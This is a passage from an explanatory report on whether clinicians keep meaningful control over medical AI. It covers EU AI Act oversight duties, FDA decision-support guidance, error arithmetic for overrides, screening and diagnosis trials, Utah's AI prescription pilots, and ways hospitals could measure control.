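The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, places the heaviest duties on AI that it classes as high-risk. This includes AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the medical-device rules require an independent body to assess the product before sale. Those rules require an assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so most image readers and risk scores will be high-risk.

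Under Article 14, developers must design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can do the following:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it

Much of this is the tracing condition in legal language. Understanding a system's "capacities and limitations" is close to what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require, and Article 14, like them, does not require knowledge of the mechanism. Article 13 supports Article 14 by requiring instructions that state the system's accuracy and foreseeable risks. A dermatologist could learn from them which moles a program handles badly.

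But Article 14 only obliges developers to make oversight possible, so a developer could comply without showing that clinicians catch the system's errors. The provision on automation bias is particularly weak, because even physicians trained in AI did worse with flawed advice in Qazi's trial. The article also gives patients no part in oversight. The oncologist must be able to reject the recommended chemotherapy, but the article doesn't require anyone to ask the pianist first about the risk to her fingers.

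Article 26 requires organisations that use the system, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the developer if they have reason to think it poses a risk. Article 26 does more for control than anything else in the Act, because it makes the hospital provide what clinicians cannot get alone. A radiologist with a few seconds per film could argue that the hospital had not given the necessary support.

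Article 26 does not specify how much support is necessary, so regulators and courts will have to decide. Giorgetti and Giorgetti, in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, doubt that physicians should always bear full liability under the Act, especially if their oversight consists of reviewing outputs with "no real control". If regulators accept a named overseer and a training certificate as compliance, the article will mainly identify whom to blame.

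#### How this fits with the medical-device rules

The AI Act applies in addition to the medical-device rules, but developers will not need two separate approvals. The body that assesses a mammogram reader as a medical device will check compliance with Article 14 in the same assessment. Lawmakers confirmed this arrangement in July 2026, when they amended the Act through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) without changing the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

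The European Commission also has a new power to limit some of the EU AI Act's duties for products like medical devices, where the rules for those products already give equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to say which duties and products this affects. The power covers Articles 9 to 15, so the Commission could relax the requirement to design for oversight. It does not cover Article 26, so hospitals would still have to provide competent people with enough authority and support to oversee the system.

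The July amendments moved machinery to a part of the Act's list of product laws where the Act's own requirements mostly do not apply directly, and lawmakers will instead write equivalent ones into the machinery rules. The amendments left medical devices where they were. But the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would simplify the medical-device rules, would also amend that list. If medical devices were moved too, the protection in Article 14 would depend on what lawmakers copied into the device rules.

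#### The timetable

Neither article yet binds anyone who makes or uses clinical AI. The European Union postponed the high-risk duties for medical devices and similar products by a year, to 2 August 2028, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Even then, many products will be exempt, because the duties will apply to a system already on the market before that date only if its developer significantly changes its design afterwards. A hospital could therefore buy a lung-scan reader first sold in 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 or 26 applying to it. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes, and this may include systems used in some public hospitals.

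The exemption for unchanged systems gives developers a reason not to improve old models. Michigan's experience during the pandemic showed that a model can become unsafe simply because its patients change, but a developer would have to meet all the new requirements only if it redesigned such a model.

As of December 2026, the AI Act's main requirement for hospitals that use clinical AI concerns staff training. The original Act required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that staff knew enough about AI. The amended version requires them to take measures that support staff learning, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of knowledge. A hospital can meet this duty with a general course that does not cover the software on its wards. For the next 20 months, European clinicians can be liable for how they use AI while no AI-specific rule requires anyone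 to ensure that they can control it.

### What American regulators require

American law makes a clinician's ability to check software a condition for exempting it from regulation. In 2016, Congress removed some clinical decision support from the definition of a medical device, so developers can sell it without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency last revised in January, sets out the four conditions that software must meet:

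- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports health professionals, not patients, with recommendations.
- It enables the professional to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built the software, what data they used and how it performed in tests. They should also identify groups of patients for whom its accuracy is untested or varies a lot. The output should include any relevant gaps in the patient's data. For example, a nurse using a new sepsis model would see a warning that the score was calculated without a blood count. These recommendations apply however complex the software is, and whether or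 not its workings are a trade secret.

The FDA also holds that software for urgent decisions cannot meet the condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review and automation bias gets worse under pressure. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event from smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can therefore escape full regulation, but software that predicts such an event in the next 24 hours cannot. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA has still not explained where it draws the line between urgent and non-urgent uses. An alert that predicts a patient's decline over the next three days could be on either side.

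#### Does independent review give clinicians control?

The information the FDA recommends is close to what a clinician needs for tracing, and it is more specific than Article 14's requirements. But the guidance is not binding, and the legal test depends on what the developer intends the software to make possible, not on what clinicians do with it. The FDA says only that developers "may need" to test usability in some cases. The heat map experiments showed that intended and actual use can differ greatly. Language models widen this gap because a clinician can check every reason in a model's output and still miss the one that determined it.

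The FDA's distinction between support and direction has a similar problem. The agency treats a list of options as support and a single specific instruction as an attempt to direct the clinician, although it will not enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate. This distinction may not protect clinical judgement, since radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment accepted wrong diagnoses most often from a ranked list.

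Software that fails the conditions can still be sold as a medical device, with the FDA overseeing its safety and effectiveness. This applies to every program that reads scans, photographs of moles or heart tracings. Independent review is not a condition of sale for these products, so the FDA can authorise an image reader whose reasoning nobody can inspect. That is defensible if the agency's evidence of reliability is good, but the radiologist still has to know where the software fails, and the guidance on decision support does not address that for devices. The guidance also places no duty on hospitals comparable to Article 26, so an American hospital's governance committee decides how much training and time its staff get.

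For software that meets the conditions, the clinician's review replaces the regulator's. This could make a liability sink more likely. If a patient sues, the developer can argue that it never meant doctors to rely on the product and gave them everything they needed to check it, much as Bamboo Health says that decisions about opioids remain with the provider. In one FDA example, software lists treatments for kidney failure, and the agency expects the clinician to have enough time and training to understand the guidelines behind the list. But a general practitioner with ten minutes per patient may have access to the developer's full description and no time to read it, and the exemption would still apply because the decision was not urgent.

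## Should a clinician decide when the AI is more accurate or works alone?

A general practitioner who has no time to check a recommendation can follow it or rely on their own judgment. If the software is right more often than the doctor, patients may do worse when the doctor makes the final decision. Whether they do depends on how well the doctor chooses which recommendations to reject.

### When overrides help

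Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the clinician catches and corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the clinician wrongly overrides. The errors that reach patients are the ones the clinician missed plus the ones the clinician introduced:

joint error = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

If an AI is wrong about 500 of 10,000 patients (5%), a clinician who catches 45% of these errors leaves 275. If the clinician also overrides 3% of the 9,500 correct outputs, that adds 285 new errors. The combined error rate is then 5.6%, so the patients would have done better with the AI alone. With the same AI, a clinician who catches 80% of the errors and overrides only 1% of the correct outputs leaves 100 errors and adds 95, for a combined error rate of about 2%.

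The clinician's help and harm cancel out when *ec* = (1 − *e*)*f*, or *c*/*f* = (1 − *e*)/*e*. With an error rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 19, so to do more good than harm the clinician must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. Equivalently, more than half of the overrides must be right. In the first example, 225 out of 510 were right.

This gets harder as the AI improves. If its error rate falls to 1%, the ratio of correct to wrong outputs rises to 99, and the careful clinician who cut errors from 5% to 2% now raises them from 1% to 1.2%. The clinician is as good as before, but there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to wrongly change.

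Requiring a clinician's overrides to be right more than half the time makes sense only when both kinds of mistake do equal harm. If a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a needless biopsy, a radiologist who orders a biopsy for a patient the AI has cleared needs to be right just over one time in ten, while one who dismisses the AI's warning needs to be right more than nine times in ten. Counting all errors equally can therefore make a cautious radiologist look worse than they are. The formula also assumes that rejecting a wrong answer leads to the right one, which is true when the choice is between melanoma and a harmless mole, but not when a patient's fever has thirty possible causes.

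The German melanoma experiment provides values for all three quantities. The AI was wrong in 20% of the diagnoses. Clinicians using it gave the right answer in 34% of those cases, and the wrong answer in 18% of the cases where the AI was right. Overall, clinicians using the AI were wrong 27% of the time, which was better than clinicians alone (34%) but worse than the AI alone (20%). By contrast, in Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis experiment, the AI did badly on deliberately difficult cases, and physicians who saw its advice did much better than if they had always followed it.

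### Breast screening

The best evidence that clinicians and AI work well together comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their breast scans read with AI support or by two radiologists as usual. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and also helped the radiologists read them. About 90% of the scans went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

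Screening with AI found more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it) and cut reading by 44% without recalling more healthy women. Sánchez reports that specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers discovered between screenings, often because a radiologist missed them, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76). The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have harmed the women.

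MASAI supports replacing one of two radiologists with AI. It does not show what the remaining radiologist contributes, because a radiologist read every scan. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists first read the scans without seeing the AI's results, and any scan the AI scored above a set risk went to a joint discussion even if no radiologist had flagged it. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. The radiologist cannot defer to the AI during the first reading, so their errors are more likely to differ from the AI's.

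Software also does well when it reads mammograms alone. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that one system outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists on sets of mammograms from earlier experiments. The other 39% did at least as well as the software, so whether a hospital's AI is more accurate than its clinicians depends on which clinicians it is compared with.

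### Diagnosis with language models

The results are less favourable for open-ended diagnosis. In 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians complex written cases and let half of them use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians might have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but did not test these explanations.

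GPT-4 is now several generations old, and later experiments found larger benefits for physicians. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2025), Daniel McDuff and colleagues at Google asked 20 clinicians to list possible diagnoses for 302 difficult published cases. The lists included the right diagnosis 44.4% of the time when clinicians used search engines and 51.7% when they also had Google's model. The model's own lists included it 59.1% of the time. In a second trial by Goh and colleagues, published in 2025, physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher on patient management decisions than those without it, and about the same as the model alone.

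In the 2026 experiments by Spitzer, Chanda, Cusacovich and their colleagues, AI advice raised clinicians' accuracy by at most 10 to 12 points. But better advice can produce such gains even if the clinician adds nothing to it. In both 2025 studies, physicians benefited from the model but showed no sign of improving on it.

Physicians can still be needed to catch rare, serious mistakes that do not show up in average accuracy. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) describes a test of five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on one head CT scan. One model mistook a stroke caused by a blocked vessel for a bleed. The distinction matters because clot-dissolving drugs can make a bleed fatal. A single scan cannot establish an error rate, but a doctor with ordinary training might well catch that mistake.

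Sánchez offers a plausible explanation for why AI has helped more in screening than in diagnosis. Mammogram AI marks a spot that a radiologist can check at a glance, whereas a language model gives a conclusion in fluent prose, and checking it takes much the same reasoning as reaching a conclusion unaided. Quick checks make it easier to catch errors without rejecting correct outputs. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis, since none of the trials tested it.

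### Screening without a clinician

The best-known system that diagnoses on its own is IDx-DR, which uses photographs of the retina taken in an ordinary clinic to decide whether a person with diabetes needs to see an eye specialist. In its main trial, with 900 participants, it detected 87.2% of those with diabetic eye disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. In 2018 the FDA authorised it to give patients results without a specialist checking them first.

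Suppose 1,000 people use the system and 200 have the disease. The system finds 174 of them, misses 26 and sends 74 healthy people to a specialist. An eye specialist might miss fewer, but many people with diabetes never have the recommended yearly eye examination. If half of the 200 skipped it, even a perfect specialist would find only 100. The trial measured only accuracy, so it does not show how many people kept their sight because of the system.

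Such a system meets the tracking condition if the people who run it use it only for suitable patients and act on its referrals. They must also tell patients that it checks only for diabetic eye disease, because someone with early glaucoma could otherwise take a clear result to mean that their eyes are healthy.

Tracing would require the person responsible to know that the system misses about one case in eight, and for which patients it is unreliable. That person could be a manager at the company or a doctor who runs the screening programme. It could hardly be the assistant who takes the photographs, because they have no way to judge the result.

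Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company that makes the system, argues that makers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its diagnoses, and his company carries malpractice insurance to cover this. The American Medical Association adopted a similar position in 2019. Under this arrangement, general practitioners are not held liable for the system's errors on images they cannot read. Insurance alone does not satisfy tracing, since a company can pay for errors it does not understand. But a company that pays for missed cases has a financial reason to look for them, which is useful when patients may notice nothing for years.

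### When a doctor reviews the AI's consultation later

An AI can also talk to the patient while a doctor checks its work afterwards. This falls between a doctor deciding at the bedside and an AI working alone. Google researchers tested one such arrangement in *Towards Physician-Centered Oversight of Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2025). An AI system interviewed patient actors by text without giving them individual medical advice, then sent a summary, a proposed diagnosis and a plan to a primary care doctor, who made the decision.

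Across 60 scenarios, the decisions were better than when nurse practitioners, physician assistants or other primary care doctors did the interviews under the same restriction. The restriction may have hampered the humans more, since doctors normally discuss what might be wrong when they interview patients.

The reviewing doctor can stop a mistake before it affects the patient, and may be able to give a case more attention than in a crowded clinic. But the doctor depends on the questions the AI asked. If the AI didn't ask a malaria patient about travel, even a careful doctor will approve a sensible plan for flu. To respond to the patient's reasons, the doctor needs to be able to ask the patient more questions and have enough time to do so.

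A doctor who reviews a decision after the patient has received treatment can only limit the harm from an error or prevent the next one. Utah has approved this kind of review for prescriptions.

### AI prescribing in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The patient proves their identity and answers questions about their condition, side effects and other medicines. The AI either approves a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state went further in September 2026 and let Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne creams and gels, based on photographs of the face and answers to medical questions.

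Both pilots begin with a doctor checking everything and then reduce the checks.

| Stage | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla Health (first acne prescriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| First | A physician approves every renewal before the pharmacy receives it | A physician approves every prescription, for 100 patients |
| Second | The AI sends renewals itself, and physicians check 10% of cases | The AI prescribes by itself for 500 patients, with daily review afterwards |
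| Third | Physicians check a random sample | Physicians check a sample every week |

These stages come from the companies' plans. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes stricter early checks for pilots like Nolla's, with two independent physicians approving each prescription at first, and weekly rather than daily review in the second stage. Anyone meant to be accountable for these prescriptions would need to know which version applies.

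Neither system had a long record of acting alone by the autumn of 2026. Doctronic was still in its first stage seven months after the partnership began, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state had raised the requirement for leaving that stage from 250 cases in total to 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs, and the state must approve the move. Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026, and continuing past that required a new state decision. Two further pilots, one for renewals and one for pelvic floor therapy, had state approval but had not begun in early October.

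#### What the early figures show

Doctronic's first five months of results give a rough idea of how often doctors override the AI and whether they are right to. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information instead, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two supported the renewal 97% of the time.

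For every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended about 720 renewals, and the first physician questioned 65 of them. The second physician sided with the AI on about 43 of those 65. If the second physician was right, only a third of the first physician's objections were justified. At least half would need to be justified if a needless objection did as much harm as a wrong renewal. But delaying a renewal to ask another question usually does much less harm than renewing a dangerous drug, so objecting this often may still have been sensible.

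The figures cannot include errors that both physicians missed. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, and they relied on the information the AI had gathered. The state has since begun an independent review.

The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of these refusals unnecessary. Adam Oskowitz, one of the company's founders, said it could "tune the system" to approve more. That would spare some patients a delay, but it would also save the company physicians' time, so the company has a business reason as well as a medical one to change the setting. The state says it writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing from passing fewer cases to doctors.

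Agreement with physicians is a weak test of whether an AI is ready to work alone, because inattentive physicians make agreement higher. Under the state's rules for pilots like Nolla's, the AI and the physicians must agree at least 95% of the time before the checks become lighter. Suppose the AI is right in 90% of cases. If physicians catch every error, agreement is 90% and the pilot fails the test. If they approve nearly everything, agreement might be 98% and the pilot passes. Nolla has reported that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations, which could reflect good recommendations, deference, or both.

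#### Would these systems be under control?

Whether an AI that renews prescriptions can meet the tracking condition depends on the information it receives. Suppose a woman's blood test last month showed that her kidneys were failing, but nobody has told her. Even if she answers every question honestly, the AI will renew a drug that her kidneys can no longer clear. A doctor who had read her record would not. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether to require access to such records, and compares the information available to the AI with what doctors usually know when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair, because busy doctors often renew drugs without looking at the record. But this means ordinary practice also tracks the patient's condition poorly, so matching it is a low standard.

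The system must also respond to what the patient wants. A patient taking an antidepressant may be wondering whether to stop. An AI that is only allowed to renew or refuse a prescription cannot help with that decision, so it has to detect the patient's doubt and refer them to a doctor. Utah requires the pilots to let patients ask for a human at any point.

For tracing, the state requires companies to send every prescription under a supervising physician's licence and to insure themselves against harm. Patients can still sue, but the legal scholar Michelle Mello notes in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) that the state agreed not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic. Patients can ask the physician named on the prescription, but that physician may not understand how the AI fails, and in the later stages will never have seen most of the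 prescriptions.

If one physician's name is on 20,000 renewals a year and the AI gets 1% of them wrong, 200 prescriptions will be wrong, and a 10% sample would contain about 20 of them. Reading the sample could show the physician which drugs cause trouble, but it would not help the other 180 patients. Oskowitz hopes that AI will let doctors manage thousands more patients than they can today, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). At that scale, tracing could only apply to the physician's decisions about the system, such as which drugs it may renew and when to switch it off. The physician would need the review results and the power to act on them, and would have to accept having to explain those decisions to a patient who was harmed.

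During the pilot, flecainide was removed from Doctronic's list of drugs. It treats abnormal heart rhythms but can be dangerous for people with other heart disease. Removing it protected every later patient more reliably than a physician checking each renewal would have. But a mistake that does harm within hours requires checks before the patient takes the drug. Reviewing acne prescriptions a day later is easier to defend, because the usual harm from a badly chosen cream is sore skin.

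The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement with Doctronic only after it took effect, and in April asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board argued that each renewal requires a licensed practitioner to reassess the patient, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*. The state refused. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026) replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the pilot began. State officials and the board have since formed a joint working group. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous".

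About three months into the pilot, an update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit. Physicians were still approving every renewal then, so the lack of incidents is little evidence of how the AI would perform alone. Federal law is another uncertainty. Utah can waive only its own rules, and the FDA may have authority over such software, though it has signalled that it does not plan to intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

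### Di Nucci on delegation

Supporters of these pilots can dispute the claim that doctors give up control when they delegate. Ezio Di Nucci, who holds that people remain responsible for the tasks they delegate, argues in *The Control Paradox* (2020) that we often hand tasks to technology to gain control. The paradox is that delegating can also make us lose control, because we no longer do the task ourselves.

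For example, someone with type 1 diabetes may use a pump that measures their blood sugar and adjusts their insulin. They no longer decide each dose, but their blood sugar stays closer to the level they want, even while they sleep. Similarly, a doctor who sets the rules for renewals and spends the day on difficult cases may have more control over patients' health than one who signs hundreds of renewals without reading them.

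This is convincing about the pump, partly because its wearer chooses the target, sees the readings, feels the symptoms of low blood sugar and can turn the pump off. A doctor whose name is on 20,000 renewals gets much less feedback. A patient who has a bad reaction may go to an emergency department that never tells the doctor. Delegating can also shift control over treatment from the doctor to the company, if the company decides how cautious the AI should be. So delegation increases a person's control over an outcome only when that person still sets the aim, learns how things turn out and can take the task back.

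### Better results or a person who decides?

The argument for letting the AI decide is simple when it makes fewer errors alone. In the first example, giving the clinician the final say led to wrong results for 60 more patients in every 10,000. If an AI consistently did better alone, a hospital would have to justify to those patients why it let a clinician overrule the AI.

The benefit of using AI can be larger when the alternative is no care. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic noted that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. A patient who would otherwise run out of blood pressure tablets should compare the AI with having no tablets, and a modest error rate may then be acceptable. But if officials always make that comparison, rural patients could be left permanently with a service that city patients would refuse. A state that relies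 on this comparison should also consider what the same money would achieve if spent on more nurses or pharmacists.

Defenders of the clinician can answer that an error rate from a trial may not last. Suppose an AI that is normally wrong 1% of the time is suddenly wrong 20% of the time, for example because a software update mixes up two laboratory values. A clinician who catches 80% of errors and wrongly overrides 1% of correct outputs has these effects per 10,000 patients:

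| AI's error rate | Wrong with the AI alone | Wrong with the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (normal) | 100 | 119 |
| 20% (faulty) | 2,000 | 480 |

With a clinician deciding, 19 more patients get a wrong result when the AI is working normally, and 1,520 fewer do when it is faulty. Keeping the clinician is therefore worthwhile if the AI is faulty more than about 1.2% of the time, or four and a half days a year. This is a good argument for keeping clinicians involved even when the AI is very accurate. But it assumes that clinicians who have seen almost no errors for months would still catch 80% of them, and the evidence on inattention makes that doubtful. Automatic monitoring that detected faults within hours would also remove much of the benefit of keeping the clinician.

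The formula also assumes that every output is either right or wrong. That is reasonable for deciding whether a mole is a melanoma, but not for the pianist's chemotherapy, where the right answer depends on her values. If her oncologist departed from the guideline for her sake, a study that used the guideline as the standard would count this as a wrong override. Accuracy at detecting disease is therefore no evidence that a system is good at choosing treatment. This does not prove that only a human can make the decision, since an AI could ask about her wishes and take them into account.

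Others think patients are owed a person who decides, however accurate the software is. Pellegrino argues that the clinician's promise to the patient makes treatment more than a technical service. *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, a 2026 editorial, takes the more practical view that the evidence supports supervised use in some settings but not autonomous prescribing. Supervision would still let a person explain a decision, apologise and make an exception.

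The best reply is that a person can do all of this without making every decision. A doctor who runs a retinal screening programme can explain why it missed someone's disease and change the rules afterwards. A clinician who approves whatever the AI suggests has formally made the decision but may be unable to explain it to the patient. Requiring a human decision protects patients only if the person making it has their own reasons for it. The reply is weaker for someone who has just learned that they have cancer. They may need to talk to someone who knows them, and the director of a programme with 50,000 patients can't be that person.

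A more practical objection, from Toma and Yusupov, is that automating routine cases leaves clinicians with only the hardest ones, and that their expertise will decline. Nolla hopes that its app will free dermatologists for complex cases. A dermatologist who never sees mild acne might become slower to recognise a rash that only resembles it. However, a specialist with a long waiting list may still see plenty of ordinary cases, and a hospital could deliberately keep some for trainees. The risk is plausible, but Toma and Yusupov do not measure it, so its size is unknown.

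Patients might settle part of the dispute by choosing for themselves. Someone who wants a repeat prescription for acne cream tonight may reasonably prefer the AI, while someone else may accept a two-week wait to see a doctor. That choice is fair only if patients know how often the AI and the doctor are wrong, and the wait for a doctor is short enough to be a real alternative. Individual choice works badly for screening decisions that affect everyone, such as whether a health service should pay for a second radiologist, because the 60 patients who lose a correct result are not the same people as those who feel reassured that a doctor had the final say.

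## How could a hospital check whether its clinicians are in control?

Patients who are reassured that a doctor had the final say assume that the doctor had some control over the result. No hospital can yet check this with a validated test. van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, noted that nobody had validated a questionnaire on how much control people have over work they share with AI. In 2024, *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* still found only a few proposals for measuring meaningful human control. A hospital that claims its clinicians are in control without testing the claim falls into what Hille and colleagues call the labelling gap.

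### Three proposed measures

van der Waa and colleagues propose measuring three things:

- **Experienced control:** whether the people who work with the system, or who configure it beforehand, feel in control.
- **Compliance with ethical guidelines:** whether the people and the machine together followed the written rules for the task, such as a triage protocol.
- **Compliance with moral values:** whether the responsible person finds what they did together ethically appropriate, since people can obey every rule and still be dishonest or disrespectful.

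None of these measures requires a human to approve each decision. The two compliance measures test part of the tracking condition, because they compare what the system did with human reasons. But a decision can match those reasons by luck. A tool that sends every patient to an ordinary ward will comply with a triage guideline on a day when nobody is very ill. To test tracking, a hospital has to change the reasons and see whether the decision changes too. The measure of moral values uses only the clinician's view, and the clinician may approve of chemotherapy that the pianist would have refused.

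### The triage simulation

van der Waa and colleagues tried out the measure of experienced control in the Netherlands in November 2020. Seven health professionals took part, four with experience of triage as volunteers and three from hospitals. In a simulated pandemic, they had to send each patient home, to a ward or to intensive care. Beds ran out, and patients got worse while they waited. Each professional first sorted 16 patients alone and then worked with a machine under three divisions of labour, thinking aloud and answering questions after each round.

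| Division of labour | What the machine did | What the professional did | Sense of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommended a place and estimated chances of survival | Made every decision | Adequate |
| Shared work | Took the routine patients and passed on dilemmas, such as two patients needing one bed | Decided the dilemmas and could take back any patient | Partial, because most found it hard to keep an overview |
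| Autonomous machine | Decided everything, using the professional's earlier answers about which patients to prioritise | Watched, without being able to intervene | None |

Five of the seven participants ranked the advice arrangement first, and six ranked the autonomous machine last. On average, they rated their agreement that they felt responsible for the patients at 4.58 out of 5 with advice and 4.16 with shared work. They felt least responsible when the machine decided everything. None felt that answering the questionnaire gave them control, though some noticed the machine following their answers.

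van der Waa and colleagues conclude that people feel more in control when they see the effects of their choices quickly. That is plausible, but the professionals with the autonomous machine also had no power to overrule it, so the simulation cannot separate the effect of delay from the effect of being unable to intervene. Everyone also went through the arrangements in the same order, and seven people are too few for the averages to mean much.

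The professionals hardly read the machine's explanations. One said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients." Yet afterwards they rated the explanations as useful, so a hospital that only asked its staff would have been misled about how they used them.

The finding about delay matters most for governance committees, which set a threshold and may not see its effects for months. If committee members feel as little responsibility as the professionals who answered the questionnaire, they do not meet the part of tracing that requires someone to accept responsibility.

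### Why feeling in control is weak evidence

With the advice arrangement, the professionals said they had adequate control and that all their decisions fitted their own values. But many changed their minds when the advice differed from their own opinion, because they thought it reflected what doctors in general would decide. "All those other doctors probably know best," one said. The advice came from the answers of ten people with no relevant expertise, so many of the professionals felt in control while deferring to a source they had misunderstood.

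People can also have control without feeling that they do. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory, people can control effects that occur much later, so a committee that feels remote from its sepsis alerts may still control them. Questionnaires are more useful for finding out whether people accept responsibility, which depends partly on how they see their own role.

Clinicians' confidence is also a poor guide to whether they are in control. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, a study of early tooth decay, AI made participants more confident in both their right and their wrong answers. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers narrowed for students and general dentists, while specialist radiologists kept a larger gap. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the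 correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not, but their confidence did not depend on whether the AI was right.

Clinicians' accounts of their own behaviour may also be unreliable. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 2 of 65 radiologists agreed that they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. In the experiment with 200 mammograms that AuntMinnieEurope described, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice about a third of the time. The radiologists and tools were different, so the contrast does not prove that anyone misjudged themselves, but a hospital that relied on such a survey would expect almost no deference to the AI. Filippo Pesapane, the Milan breast radiologist who led the mammogram experiment, calls automation bias "invisible from the inside" in *What should we teach radiology residents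 now that the algorithm reads too?*

### What to measure instead

A hospital can learn more from what clinicians do. Each measurement in the table tests part of tracking, tracing or both, and each misses something different.

| What to measure | What it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides, sorted by whether the AI was right | Tracking: whether disagreement responds to the facts | Cases in which nobody learns the true diagnosis |
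| Time spent per case | Both conditions: whether clinicians have a chance to notice a problem | What clinicians did with the time |
| Results on planted wrong outputs | Tracking: whether clinicians correct the AI's errors | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
| Unaided performance at intervals | Tracing: whether clinicians can still tell when an output looks wrong | Whether they use that skill when the AI is on |
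| Whether patients' objections change decisions | Tracking: whether patients' reasons count | Objections that patients never voice |

None of these shows whether anybody accepts responsibility. To find out, the hospital could ask the person in charge of the tool how often it is wrong, which patients it fails on, and what they would say to someone it had harmed. The hospital could then compare the answers with its own test results. Everyone in the tracing table for the sepsis alert would have struggled with at least one of these questions.

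#### Overrides and time

To tell correct overrides from incorrect ones, a hospital needs to record the clinician's first decision, the AI's output and the final decision, as *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends. It must then add the true diagnosis once that is known. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and they rejected the AI's answer in 104 of the 499 (20.8%). That rate alone would not show how often their final diagnosis was correct. It was correct in only 31.7% of the cases where they rejected the AI's answer, compared with 95.9% of those where they accepted it. Some of the rejected answers were also wrong, so not every incorrect override did harm.

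A hospital could also look for cases where clinicians should have overridden the AI but didn't. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, junior doctors read children's X-rays with and without AI. For every 1,000 patients, AI led them to correct about 41 wrong diagnoses and abandon about 15 right ones. A department could track both figures over time, because an override rate alone would not show either.

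The override rate also depends on the software's design. In *SimClinician* (2025), a simulation of psychologists working with a diagnostic AI, adding a confirmation step for overrides sharply increased acceptance of the AI's advice. A hospital whose override rate falls after a software update should check whether disagreeing now takes an extra click before concluding that the staff or the AI has changed.

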